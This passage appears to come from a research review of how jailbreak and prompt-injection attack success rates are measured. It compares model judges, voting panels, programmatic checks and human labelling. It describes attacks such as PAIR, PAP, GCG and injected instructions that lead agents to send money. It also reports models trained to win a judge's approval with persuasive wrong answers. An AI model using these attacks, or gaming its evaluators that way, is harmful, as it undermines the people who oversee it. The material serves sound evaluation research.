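| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |

Qwen2.5-7B, for example, found only 47 of about 270 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 3 others. Its precision is the best in the table, but a team using it would report an attack success rate of 8%, while people would report 45%.

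The spread is probably wider than it would be among the judges most researchers would pick. The three prompted models were small, and Gao ran them in a compressed form with one untuned rubric, whose wording may account for some of the missed harm. GPT-4 agreed with people 88% of the time in HarmBench's own comparison, while Qwen2.5-7B agreed with them 62% of the time in Gao's test. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage, because the team that trained it had collected these responses and defined success for the labellers. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, while Gao's rubric counted only responses that provided harmful content, so some of the "missed" successes may reflect the stricter definition.

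The same choice can make a defence look better than it is. Gao added one refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. Phi-3.5-mini then reversed its verdict on 39% of the responses it had correctly flagged as harmful, Qwen2.5-3B on 88%, and the HarmBench classifier on only 0.4%.

Suppose a new defence only teaches the target to apologise before complying in full. At these rates, Phi-3.5-mini would flag about 107 of the 270 harmful responses instead of 175, and the defence would seem to work. The HarmBench classifier's count would barely change. A team that tried both judges might sincerely conclude that the HarmBench classifier was too insensitive to detect the improvement, and report the Phi-3.5-mini result.

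### When the gap between judges isn't constant

If one judge were stricter than another by the same amount everywhere, switching between them would change every figure but not the rankings. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this by having two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's, score the same 5.27 million responses. The test covered ten attacks, 25 models and 300 HarmBench goals.

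StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest, but the size of the gap varied. Beyer and colleagues report differences of up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% for specific models. The gap varied substantially even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. A developer who fine-tunes a model for safety and compares it with a close relative could therefore measure a different improvement with each judge. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate. It also counted every intermediate attempt as a chance to succeed, which magnifies small differences in false positive rates.

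Sometimes the person reporting the figure hasn't chosen the judge. A company that scans its chatbot with garak, the open-source tool that NVIDIA's study used, gets the detectors that garak's developers selected. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared those default detectors with a prompted judge, Grok-4.1, on the same set of about 23,000 responses from three models. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six categories.

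To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference. In those 22 categories, the default detectors agreed with it on 72% of responses and Grok-4.1 on 89%. For malware generation, the default detectors agreed with it on 21% and Grok-4.1 on 95%, which casts further doubt on the malware results in NVIDIA's study. But the default detectors did better in four categories, so replacing them all would have made some figures less accurate. The check on GPT-5.2 itself was fairly limited. The first author labelled 200 responses and agreed with it on 93% of them.

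*When Scanners Lie* also reports that an ASR can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. For each category, the study calculated this range by adding the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed to the ASR and subtracting it, not by comparing the two judges' ASRs. Those ASRs would differ by the full share only if the same judge marked the attack successful in every disagreement. If each judge did so in half of them, the ASRs would be equal.

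Judges that run on the same model can also differ because of their instructions. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six published judges on two human-labelled sets. Five ran on the same Qwen model, and the sixth was HarmBench's classifier. One of the sets contains 330 responses in which GPT-4o mini hadn't refused, and people considered 73 of them successful attacks.

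The best judge on that set was JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It missed 6 successes and wrongly accepted 10 failures. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, missed 18 successes and wrongly accepted 30 failures. These counts follow from the rates Mu reports.

The resulting attack success rates (ASRs) are surprisingly close, at 23% with JADES and 26% with JailbreakBench, compared with 22% when people judge the responses. JailbreakBench's false positives and false negatives mostly cancelled out, but they would not on a safer target. If none of the responses were real successes and the false positive rates stayed the same, the ASR would be 4% with JADES and 12% with JailbreakBench. A judge that looks adequate on a weakly defended model may therefore exaggerate an attack's success on a safer one.

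### AMT-X's lenient and strict rules

Even with the judge fixed, designers have to decide how much harm counts as a successful attack. AMT-X's jury answers a checklist with three critical items: whether the response is complete and structured, whether it contains real values instead of placeholders, and whether it gives specific steps that a person could follow. A response must pass at least one critical item under the lenient rule and all three under the strict rule. Shen and colleagues ran the same 42 attacks three times, covering six target models and seven goals.

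| Run | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 of 42 (100%) | 28 of 42 (66.7%) |
| B | 41 of 42 (97.6%) | 29 of 42 (69.0%) |
| C | 41 of 42 (97.6%) | 33 of 42 (78.6%) |

Both columns come from the same responses and jury verdicts. In run A, changing the rule alone moves the figure by 33 points. It also changes which run looks most successful, since A has the highest rate under the lenient rule and the lowest under the strict one.

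The lenient rule also hides differences between targets. In run C, attacks on both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 succeeded for all seven goals under the lenient rule. Under the strict rule, they succeeded for all seven goals against Gemini but only four against Grok. Seven goals are too few to rank the two models.

The lenient cutoff, a score of 7 out of 10, is a convention. Shen and colleagues wrote the scoring formula so that a response with only one critical item gets exactly 7. If the formula had required two items, the figure would have fallen between the two columns. However, the team fixed the jury before the experiments and used a separate pilot to set the threshold, which limits how much either could have been tuned to the results.

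The lenient figure measures how often the target gave any usable help, and the strict figure measures how often it gave complete help. The lenient figure isn't a mistake, and the strict one isn't necessarily more accurate, because the same jury decides every item and could be wrong about all three. Comparing a lenient figure with a strict one can mislead, since one attack's 98% may look better than another's 70% only because the second team required more help before counting a success.

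Human labels don't remove this choice either. In the other set that Mu used, people sorted 400 responses into failed, partially successful and successful, and Mu counted the partially successful ones as successes. Counting them as failures would have lowered the success rate calculated from the human labels without changing any labels.

### Ten requests that were supposed to be prohibited

The choice of goals can raise a success rate before any attack begins. Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attacks, mentioned earlier, used 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of major AI providers. Sent once and unaltered, the requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, the rate was between 80% and 94%. Rates this high mean that either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests weren't harmful.

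Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in the political activities category, which has ten requests, succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues compared each request with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying with one request would clearly violate the policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless.

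Many of the requests ask whether a model can do something instead of asking it to do it. One asks whether it can produce campaign materials for various demographic groups. Llama 3 replied that it could and asked for more details, but produced no materials. It also refused the one request that was clearly prohibited. A target that refused only that request and answered the other nine would still have a 90% attack success rate in this category.

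This was one team's reading of one category out of 16. Between one and eight of the ten requests are prohibited, depending on how a reader judges the borderline cases, so at least two shouldn't count.

Mild requests are easy for every attack, so they raise all the success rates without particularly favouring one attack, and they leave less room for a good attack to stand out. They are more useful for showing that a model is unsafe than for showing that a new attack is better than an old one.

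Dropping requests can favour a particular attack. Suppose an attack works on 40 of 100 requests, and the team discards 20 that seemed unsuitable in early trials. If the attack had failed on all 20, its success rate rises to 50%. Keeping only the hardest requests would lower the rate. Beyer and colleagues found papers that used as few as 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, and say that many explain little or nothing about how they selected them. Teams usually use fewer requests for innocent reasons, such as limited computing power or a wish to remove poor-quality requests.

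The choice of attacks also affects how safe a defence appears. HarmBench's developers trained a defence called R2D2 against GCG, an attack that tries to make the model open its reply with a set phrase. Beyer and colleagues note that R2D2 holds up fairly well against other attacks with this aim. They also note that it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies on such phrases much less. A test that used only attacks like GCG would make R2D2 look considerably safer than it is.

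### From first place to last

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much these choices can change a ranking. The study ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests from AdvBench and scored the results three ways: by matching refusal phrases, by using a trained classifier, and by having Qwen3-30B apply StrongREJECT's rubric. The table gives success rates for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

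| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| DeepInception (fictional scenarios) | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 62% | 7% | 53% |

The translation attack ranks first of the eight under two methods and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna responses that a scoring model had selected for this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses don't answer the request, so in this case the third method's low figure is closer to the truth.

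The other disagreements are harder to settle. The classifier counted none of DeepInception's responses as successes, while Qwen3-30B counted 37%, and the study has no human labels for them. The table also compares whole scoring procedures, not just judges, because the methods handled multiple responses differently. Phrase matching counted a goal as a success if any response passed, the classifier scored only the response that a separate model had selected, and Qwen3-30B used the highest score it gave any response.

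The number of attempts also affects the figure. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack described earlier led DeepInception by 64% to 32% under the original settings. The researchers then gave DeepInception five responses per goal instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. DeepInception then led by 66% to 16%. An author could defensibly report either set-up.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also discloses that its final judge, Qwen3-30B, helped produce some of the attacks. The model wrote PAP's rewordings and guided PAIR's search. PAP ranks first under Qwen3-30B but seventh of eight under phrase matching, which might suggest that the judge is biased towards its own rewordings. On Vicuna, Qwen3-30B marked PAP as successful on all 50 goals and gave each the highest possible score.

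PAIR shows the opposite pattern, with a lower success rate when judged by Qwen3-30B than by either of the other methods, even though Qwen3-30B steered the attack. PAP's result can also be explained without favouritism. The judge's instructions contain the original request and the target's response but not PAP's rewording, so Qwen3-30B wasn't directly grading its own writing. It also took the best of five responses for each goal, using a rubric that required the higher score when it was unsure. Human labels for PAP's responses would show whether the persuasion worked or the judge's scores were too high.

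### Do authors choose in their own favour?

Authors can influence the success rate they report. Beyer and colleagues say that most papers report an attack at one setting, typically the one with the highest success rate for the available resources. They don't count how many papers do this, and the practice isn't necessarily misleading if every attack in a comparison gets the same treatment.

Putting less effort into rival attacks may be a larger problem. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 2 7B with and without correct handling of an invisible space at the start of the model's answers. After 250 steps, the success rate was 91% with the correction and 63% without it. The bug produces no error message, and a team that wants its own attack to do better is more likely to find such a bug there than in a rival's attack, so the comparison would be biased even if everyone were trying to be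 fair.

In one comparison, a model's apparent safety advantage shrank when human labels replaced an automatic judge's. OpenAI compared its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. Beyer and colleagues estimate from a chart that the judge rated 88% of o1's responses safe and 79% of Claude's, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human labels raised o1's figure to 92% and Claude's further, to 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38).

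This isn't good evidence that OpenAI picked a favourable judge. StrongREJECT supplies both the requests and a judge, so using them together was an ordinary choice, and OpenAI published the human results in an appendix. Beyer and colleagues consider the work's overall findings sound because larger internal tests support them. The case does show how an error in a developer's favour can reach the main text while the correction stays in the appendix.

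Two other results did not reveal a bias towards authors' own work. Each of the sets Mu used came from a team that had also designed one of the judges. If those teams had shaped the data around their own ideas of success, each judge should have come first on its own team's set. JADES did, but it also came first on the set from JailMeter's team, where JailMeter was not among the top three. However, Mu ran both judges on a different model from the ones their designers had used, which may have removed some of their advantage on their own teams' sets.

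*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran a broader test, using AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and running them under the original papers' settings. The new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, with 16 attacks scoring higher and 14 lower. If authors often reported a lucky run, the new rates should have been lower on average. Individual results still differed from the published figures by an average of 5.7 points, and by as much as 20.

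This counts against widespread cherry-picking of lucky runs and against large numbers of irreproducible published figures. But matching the original settings also means keeping any choices that may have raised the figure. If a team tried five judges and picked the one that counted the most attacks as successful, a faithful reproduction would use the same judge and get the same inflated figure. Detecting the inflation would require results from the other four judges.

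## Does scoring with a separate judge or a panel remove the bias?

When one judge both guides an attack and scores it, an obvious remedy is to score the attack with a held-out judge, one whose scores the attacker never received. The idea comes from machine learning, where researchers train a model on one set of examples and test it on another. A model can memorise accidental details of its training examples, but these don't help it on new ones. Likewise, an attacker that has learned one judge's quirks shouldn't gain much from them under another judge.

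The analogy is imperfect because judges don't differ at random. Researchers usually pick test examples at random, so an accident in the training examples has no particular reason to recur in them. But if two judges learned from similar material, a response that fools one may well fool the other. A team can also turn a held-out judge into a steering judge by trying ten versions of an attack and keeping the one that judge scores highest.

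### HarmBench's two classifiers

HarmBench supplies a validation classifier for use during a search and a test classifier for the final score. Mazeika and colleagues forbid optimising against the test classifier, which they fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B. They fine-tuned the validation classifier from Mistral 7B, on half of the test classifier's data.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how different the two classifiers were by comparing the errors each made on the team's human-labelled set of about 600 responses. The validation classifier made 51 errors and the test classifier made 41, including 26 responses that both got wrong. The team concluded that the classifiers are "distinct enough" to keep the test score valid.

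They didn't compare the overlap with what chance would produce. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the expected number of shared errors would be:

51 × 41 / 600 ≈ 3.5

The actual number is more than seven times that.

| | Test classifier wrong | Test classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Validation classifier wrong | 26 | 25 |
| Validation classifier right | 15 | about 534 |

The test classifier therefore fails on half of the responses that the validation classifier gets wrong, and on less than 3% of the others. One of the published figures must be wrong, because 51 errors in 600 means 91.5% agreement with the human labels, but the paper reports 88.6%, which would mean about 68 errors. Even with 68 errors, only about 5 shared errors would be expected by chance.

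The different base models may have helped less than the team hoped because both classifiers could have learned the same mistakes from GPT-4's verdicts. Some of the 26 may also be responses that the human labellers got wrong and both classifiers got right. The counts combine missed successes with false ones, and the responses didn't come from a search against the validation classifier, so the overlap in an actual attack could be larger or smaller than half.

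### What a shared half does to the success rate

Take the earlier example of a target that never complies and a steering judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of responses. With 100 attempts per goal, the attack appears to succeed on 39% of goals. A held-out judge then scores the one accepted response for each of those goals. If it also has a false positive rate of 0.5% and its errors are independent, the reported ASR is:

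0.39 × 0.005 ≈ 0.2%

If it shares half of the steering judge's errors, the ASR is:

0.39 × 0.5 ≈ 20%

Both versions of the held-out judge are wrong on 0.5% of ordinary responses, so a normal accuracy test couldn't tell them apart. The protection also depends on showing the held-out judge only the chosen response. If it scores all 100 attempts and counts a goal as achieved when any attempt passes, its own errors build up to 39% again.

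The 20% figure depends on the search being equally likely to find shared and unshared errors. A search that exploits a quirk of the steering judge, such as giving high scores to meaningless symbols, would lose nearly all its false successes under a second judge, while a search that finds persuasive wrong answers would keep many of its false successes.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems. The only reward was approval from a judge that couldn't see the correct answers, and the models learned to write persuasive wrong answers. With a 3-billion-parameter judge from the Qwen2.5 series, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted on new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. One accepted solution, from a run with a larger judge, was correct at every step until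 it gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. That error isn't specific to one judge, and Wang found that such errors partly carried over to a judge from another family.

A better steering judge reduced the problem. When the 7-billion-parameter model from the same series steered the search, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%. Testers therefore have a reason to use a good judge inside the search even if a different judge produces the final figure.

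Scoring with a judge that wasn't used in training can still test whether an attack's gains depend entirely on one judge. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* trained its attacker on StrongREJECT's scores, then compared it with the untrained version under HarmBench's classifier. The trained attacker did better on seven of eight targets and tied on the other, with an average success rate of 70% against the untrained version's 60%. It is therefore unlikely to have learned only StrongREJECT's quirks. The comparison can't rule out errors that the two judges share, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that HarmBench's classifier could do no better than chance on responses that StrongREJECT had accepted.

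If a second judge finds no false successes among the attacks the first judge accepted, the first judge may be accurate, or both may have the same blind spots. Alotaibi and Ahmed re-scored the attacks that REPRO's own judge had accepted and found no false positives. They warn that this result can't put a limit on the share of false successes, because the judge under test had selected the attacks. But accepted attacks are the right place to look for false successes, and an accurate judge with unrelated errors could estimate their share from these attacks alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend using human labels and a judge kept entirely out of the search.

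### Successes that the second judge never sees

Many two-stage designs send only the apparent successes to the second judge, so the second stage can lower the ASR but never raise it. In the *AgentRedBench* re-scoring described earlier, Claude Haiku found harm in 52% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 56%. If GPT-5.4 had checked only the attempts that Haiku called harmful, the rate would instead have fallen to 50%.

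A held-out judge also cannot repair an attack that the steering judge has misdirected. In an earlier example, an imperfect judge's errors cut the attacker's real successes from 63% of goals to 49%. Scoring with a perfect held-out judge would remove the inflation and correctly give 49%, but the target would still look safer than it is against a well-guided attacker.

### Five judges for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

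*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) applies the two-stage design at scale. It revises the June 2026 red-team study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 mentioned earlier and adds Fable 5.1. One scorer, usually Qwen3.7 Max, rated responses during the attacks. Five judges from different companies then read every response it had flagged, and a response counted as a success only if at least four of them called it harmful. The judges were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max.

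Franco reports the confirmed successes and the share of flagged responses that survived the panel. Dividing the first by the second gives the success rate before the panel voted. PAP, the persuasion attack, makes a single attempt without feedback, so the scorer flagged its successes but didn't influence the attack.

| Target and attack | Flagged by the scorer | Confirmed by the panel |
|---|---|---|
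| Opus 4.8, PAIR | 49% | 7.7% |
| Opus 4.8, TAP | 16% | 8.5% |
| Opus 4.8, PAP | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Fable 5, PAIR | 16% | 4.7% |
| Fable 5, TAP | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| Fable 5, PAP | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fable 5.1, TAP | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| Fable 5.1, PAP | 10.6% | 7.6% |

Without the panel, PAIR would look three times as effective as TAP against Opus 4.8, but with the panel it comes slightly behind. The comparison is rough because PAIR covered only part of the list of harmful requests.

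Steering alone doesn't explain the false successes. Against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 54% of the flagged responses from TAP, which the scorer steered, and 55% of those from PAP, which it didn't. For PAIR, the share was 15.5%. PAIR could make up to 96 attempts per request, many more than TAP, so the scorer had far more chances to flag a response wrongly. If every rejected response was a false positive and the errors were independent, a false positive rate of about 0.6% per response would account for the whole gap between the scorer and the panel on PAIR.

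Those errors ended some runs early, which the panel couldn't undo. PAIR stopped as soon as the scorer reported a success, so about 1,800 of its 4,346 runs against Opus 4.8 ended on a response that the panel later rejected. Some of those runs might have succeeded if they had continued.

Franco calls the confirmed rates lower bounds because the panel never saw the successes that the scorer missed. The rates are lower bounds only if the panel wrongly confirmed fewer responses than the scorer missed, and the paper has no large human audit to show this. Franco describes a manual reading of some Fable 5.1 responses that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth of the confirmed responses opened with a refusal or a caution, but most of these then supplied what the request had asked for. The reading covered the cases where the panel was most certain, so it gives little evidence about four-to-one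 votes and none about the responses that the panel rejected.

### From one vote to five

Franco also reports the results under every voting rule, for the two attacks that all three models faced.

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 4.45% |
| 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 4.13% |
| 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 9.35% | 3.53% |
| 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 8.19% | 2.72% |
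| 5 of 5 | 1.37% | 4.11% | 0.82% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough, and clearly better when four are needed. This contradicts Franco's argument that using the same panel for every target leaves the gaps between models intact. A panel's error rates can differ between targets, just as a single judge's can.

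The Fable 5.1 column may also fall more slowly because of which responses reached the panel. In that model's TAP runs, the attacker model steered the search instead of Qwen3.7 Max, and the panel confirmed 94% of the responses the attacker model flagged. That could mean the attacker model was accurate, or that it flagged only blatant cases and missed the rest. The scorer can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.7 Max flagged the PAP responses for Fable 5.1, and the panel still confirmed a larger share of them than it did for the other models.

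Most of the drop at the bottom of the table comes from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated 20% of all the flagged responses harmful, while the other four judges ranged from 58% to 67%. Whether a vote is unanimous therefore depends largely on Gemini's rating, and the four-vote rule usually requires all four other judges to agree.

One judge that misses most real successes can make a whole panel miss many of them. Suppose five judges each catch 90% of real successes and wrongly accept 10% of failures, with independent errors. If at least four must vote for success, the panel catches 92% of real successes and accepts 0.05% of failures, which is better than any single judge on both counts. If one of the five is replaced by a judge that catches only 30% of real successes, the panel catches 74%. If all five must agree, the panel with the replacement catches 20%.

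A lenient judge can weaken a panel too. The study's earlier version used three judges and required two votes, but one judge confirmed at least 99% of flagged responses, so a success usually needed only one more vote from the other two. That version counted 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5. The five-judge panel counts 1,315 and 620.

### Three judges who agreed on every jailbreak

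*ADVERSA*, first released in March 2026, hid its panel's scores from the attacker and measured how often the judges agreed. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each scored every response from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The three models were also the targets, so one judge always scored its own response. An attack counted as a success if the median score was at least 4 and at least two scores were 4 or more, which are equivalent conditions with three judges.

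Over 112 rounds, *ADVERSA* found these rates of exact agreement:

| Pair of judges | Same score |
|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.2 | 59.8% |
| Gemini and GPT-5.2 | 51.8% |
| Claude and Gemini | 40.9% |

These figures are low. Given how often the judges used each score overall, two judges scoring at random would match about 38% of the time. But most disagreements were over whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which doesn't affect the ASR. Four of the 15 conversations were successful, and all three judges gave a 4 or 5 in each of them.

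Any one of the three judges would therefore have found the same four successes. The panel could only have removed extra successes that a single judge reported, and the published score distributions imply about three such scores among 336. *ADVERSA* treats the unanimous votes as evidence of high precision, but it has no human labels to check them against, and judges can agree and still be wrong. In this small pilot, the panel mainly helped show where the rubric was unclear.

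### How many independent votes?

Three studies measured how much extra evidence each additional judge provides, using tasks with known labels. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information about the average error:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

HarmBench's two classifiers, with an error correlation of about 0.53, are worth 1.3 judges by this measure.

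Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a similar dataset, the panel was right on 77.7% of items and the best judge on 84.2%.

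That comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Kohli used the same labels to identify the best one. A tester without labels wouldn't know which judge to pick. *SynthAVE*, a 2026 study of product labelling, found that the panel beat every individual judge, even though the 21 judge configurations were worth only 2.6 independent votes.

Using different companies' models may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between pairs of responses from a safety dataset. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. On average, each model matched the dataset's labels 71% of the time, while their majority vote matched 68%. Part of the correlation may come from questionable labels, which would make accurate judges appear to err together.

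Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent, though this may be only because weak models make more errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 2.0 to 3.1 on the safety pairs, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 67% to 71%. On a general dataset, however, the mixed panel was less accurate than the three leading models alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

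### The price of missed successes

Strict voting suits targets on which real successes are rare. Suppose a strict panel catches 60% of real successes and wrongly accepts 0.1% of failures, while a lenient one catches 95% and accepts 5%. If attacks really succeed on 2% of goals, the strict panel's measured success rate is about 1.3%, which is closer to the true rate than the lenient panel's 6.8%. If attacks succeed on half the goals, the strict panel's rate is 30%, which is far too low, while the lenient panel's is 50%.

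*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, compared the verdicts of three automated evaluators with 600 human labels. Overall agreement was 89.0%, but the evaluators missed 11.4% of real jailbreaks in cybersecurity and 33% in biology.

The leaderboard calls a jailbreak "universal" if its ASR is above 75% in at least one area of harm. The panel misses a third of real successes, so if the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short. The misses are probably uneven, since ten jailbreaks passed the threshold in biology against Grok 4.3. None passed against its successor, Grok 4.5, but the missed successes make that result weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Timm and colleagues used fixed attacks that never adapted to the target or to an evaluator's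 scores, so a panel can miss this much even without feedback between the attack and the judge.

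## Can success be established without trusting a model judge?

Some attacks produce evidence of success that a program can find, so nobody has to interpret the target's answer. Suppose the baker adds a meaningless phrase to the secret recipe, such as "stir with the green ladle". A recipe the chatbot made up would almost certainly not contain that phrase, so a program that searches for it would reject the invented recipe that the judge wrongly accepted earlier. It would also reject an answer that revealed every quantity but left out the phrase.

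### Checking the bank account instead of the answer

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this principle for AI agents that use tools such as email and banking software. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and something the agent reads along the way contains a prompt injection, such as an instruction to send money to the attacker. Each attacker goal comes with a short program, called a security function, that inspects the simulated environment after the agent finishes and returns yes or no depending on whether the goal was met. Such functions can check, for example, whether the agent sent an email or transferred funds (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

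Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a model judge because it would read the same malicious text as the agent, so an injection that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too. *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing agents, also lets testers write simple checks, such as whether the agent's browser reached a particular web address. For more complicated goals, they can use a model judge.

HarmBench checks for copyrighted text by comparing the answer directly with the original. The program splits both texts into overlapping chunks and turns each chunk into a short code called a hash. It uses a method called MinHash, which can still match a copied passage when a few words have been changed. Mazeika and colleagues chose this method because a judge can't easily tell a failed attempt to reproduce a text from a new text inspired by it. They therefore required actual copying, whereas a clear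 attempt is enough for HarmBench's other goals.

A program can check whether an attack succeeded when the goal is an exact event or text, such as a payment, a leaked password or a copied chapter. It can't assess whether propaganda is persuasive or whether dangerous instructions are detailed enough to follow. HarmBench uses a program to check for copied text in only 100 of its 400 text-only goals, and relies on a trained classifier for the other 300.

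### 26 executed actions and no successes

*SecureGARD* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, traced 477 AgentDojo attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The agent carried out an action that matched the attacker's objective in 26 of them (5.5%), but AgentDojo's security functions recorded no successes, so the official attack success rate was 0%.

Such gaps arise because the official check counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the whole goal. *AgentArmor* (2025) explains that if the attacker wants every unread email forwarded, one missing email or a misspelt address makes the attack a failure. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gives the example of a transfer to the wrong account, and adds a relaxed measure that also counts attempts with wrong or incomplete details. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the researchers themselves inserted the malicious tool call into the agent's actions.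 Even with no defence, the check didn't always record a success, in some cases because the agent hadn't yet received the data to be stolen.

Whether these are errors depends on the criterion s. If s is whether the attacker got the money, a transfer to the wrong account is a failure and the check is right. If s is whether the agent obeyed the attacker, the check has missed a success. The stricter first criterion also measures the agent's skill along with its security. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weaker models often fail to complete the attacker's task even when the injection works. Switching to a more capable model could therefore raise the ASR even if the new model is no more likely to attempt the attacker's task.

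Fixed checks can also count failed attacks as successes. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a filter that removes suspicious instructions from what an agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter cut the attack success rate to 0% on AgentDojo, but only from 69% to 16% on Agent Security Bench. They attribute the remaining 16% to that benchmark's scoring, which counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack even though several of those tools are harmless. This explanation favours their defence, but another researcher could test it by checking what the tools do.

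Padmakumar and colleagues had a similar problem in their early experiments with garak. One detector looked for image links that could carry personal data to an outside server. In a published example of a "success", the target wrote a placeholder instead of a home address, so no data leaked. They note that this happened often, because the target had no real personal data to reveal. They also warn that garak's detectors miss some successes and can mistake an unfamiliar refusal for a success.

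Searching for an exact string can fail for purely technical reasons. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) identified tool outputs that contained an injection by searching for the injected text word for word. AgentDojo had changed the line breaks in longer texts, so every output carrying one common attack was labeled "benign". The paper fixed this by running each tool call twice, with and without the injection, and comparing the outputs. An exact search could also miss the baker's planted phrase if the chatbot split it across two lines or translated it into French.

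A program gives the same verdict every time, so testers can find such mistakes and correct them. That consistency also helps an attacker trained on the program's verdicts exploit the mistakes, as GPT-Red's attackers did with the emoji rule.

### What the labeller should see

When no program can check a goal, a tester needs people to label at least some of the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues define s in terms of the target's response and the original request, not the attack's rewritten version of it, so a labeller needs only the goal and the response.

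Blind labelling hides the attack prompt, the names of the attack and target, and the judge's verdict from the labeller. An attack prompt that sets up a fictional story might make a harmful answer seem innocent. A labeller who knows which attack is the team's own may expect it to succeed, and one who sees the judge's verdict may go along with it. Mixing responses from different attacks and targets in random order makes their sources harder to guess, although a response written as a fictional diary will still reveal something about the prompt.

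Hiding the prompt also prevents the labeller from noticing when it already contains the harmful material and asks the target only to translate it, a trick that GPT-Red's filters block. A second person can check the prompts for this once the blind labels are final.

Labellers also need written criteria. Mazeika and colleagues developed the criteria for HarmBench over several months, adding rules when they found responses the existing ones didn't cover. For example, a harmful answer counts as a success even with a warning attached, but a very short or vague answer doesn't. If the goal is to get code, the answer has to contain code, not just comments about it.

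The error formula applies to human labellers too. A labeller who is right 95% of the time on both successes and failures has the same error rates as the lenient panel described earlier, and so would also report a 6.8% success rate when the true rate is 2%. If a response counts only when two such labellers independently call it a success, the reported rate falls to about 2%.

### Reading what the judge rejected

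Labelling only the responses that the judge accepted can't reveal any successes it missed, though it takes less work because there are fewer of them. For example, if an attack produces one final response for each of 1,000 goals, people could label 100 that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected.

| Judge's verdict | Responses | Labelled | Real successes found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
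| Success | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Failure | 900 | 100 | 5 | 45 |

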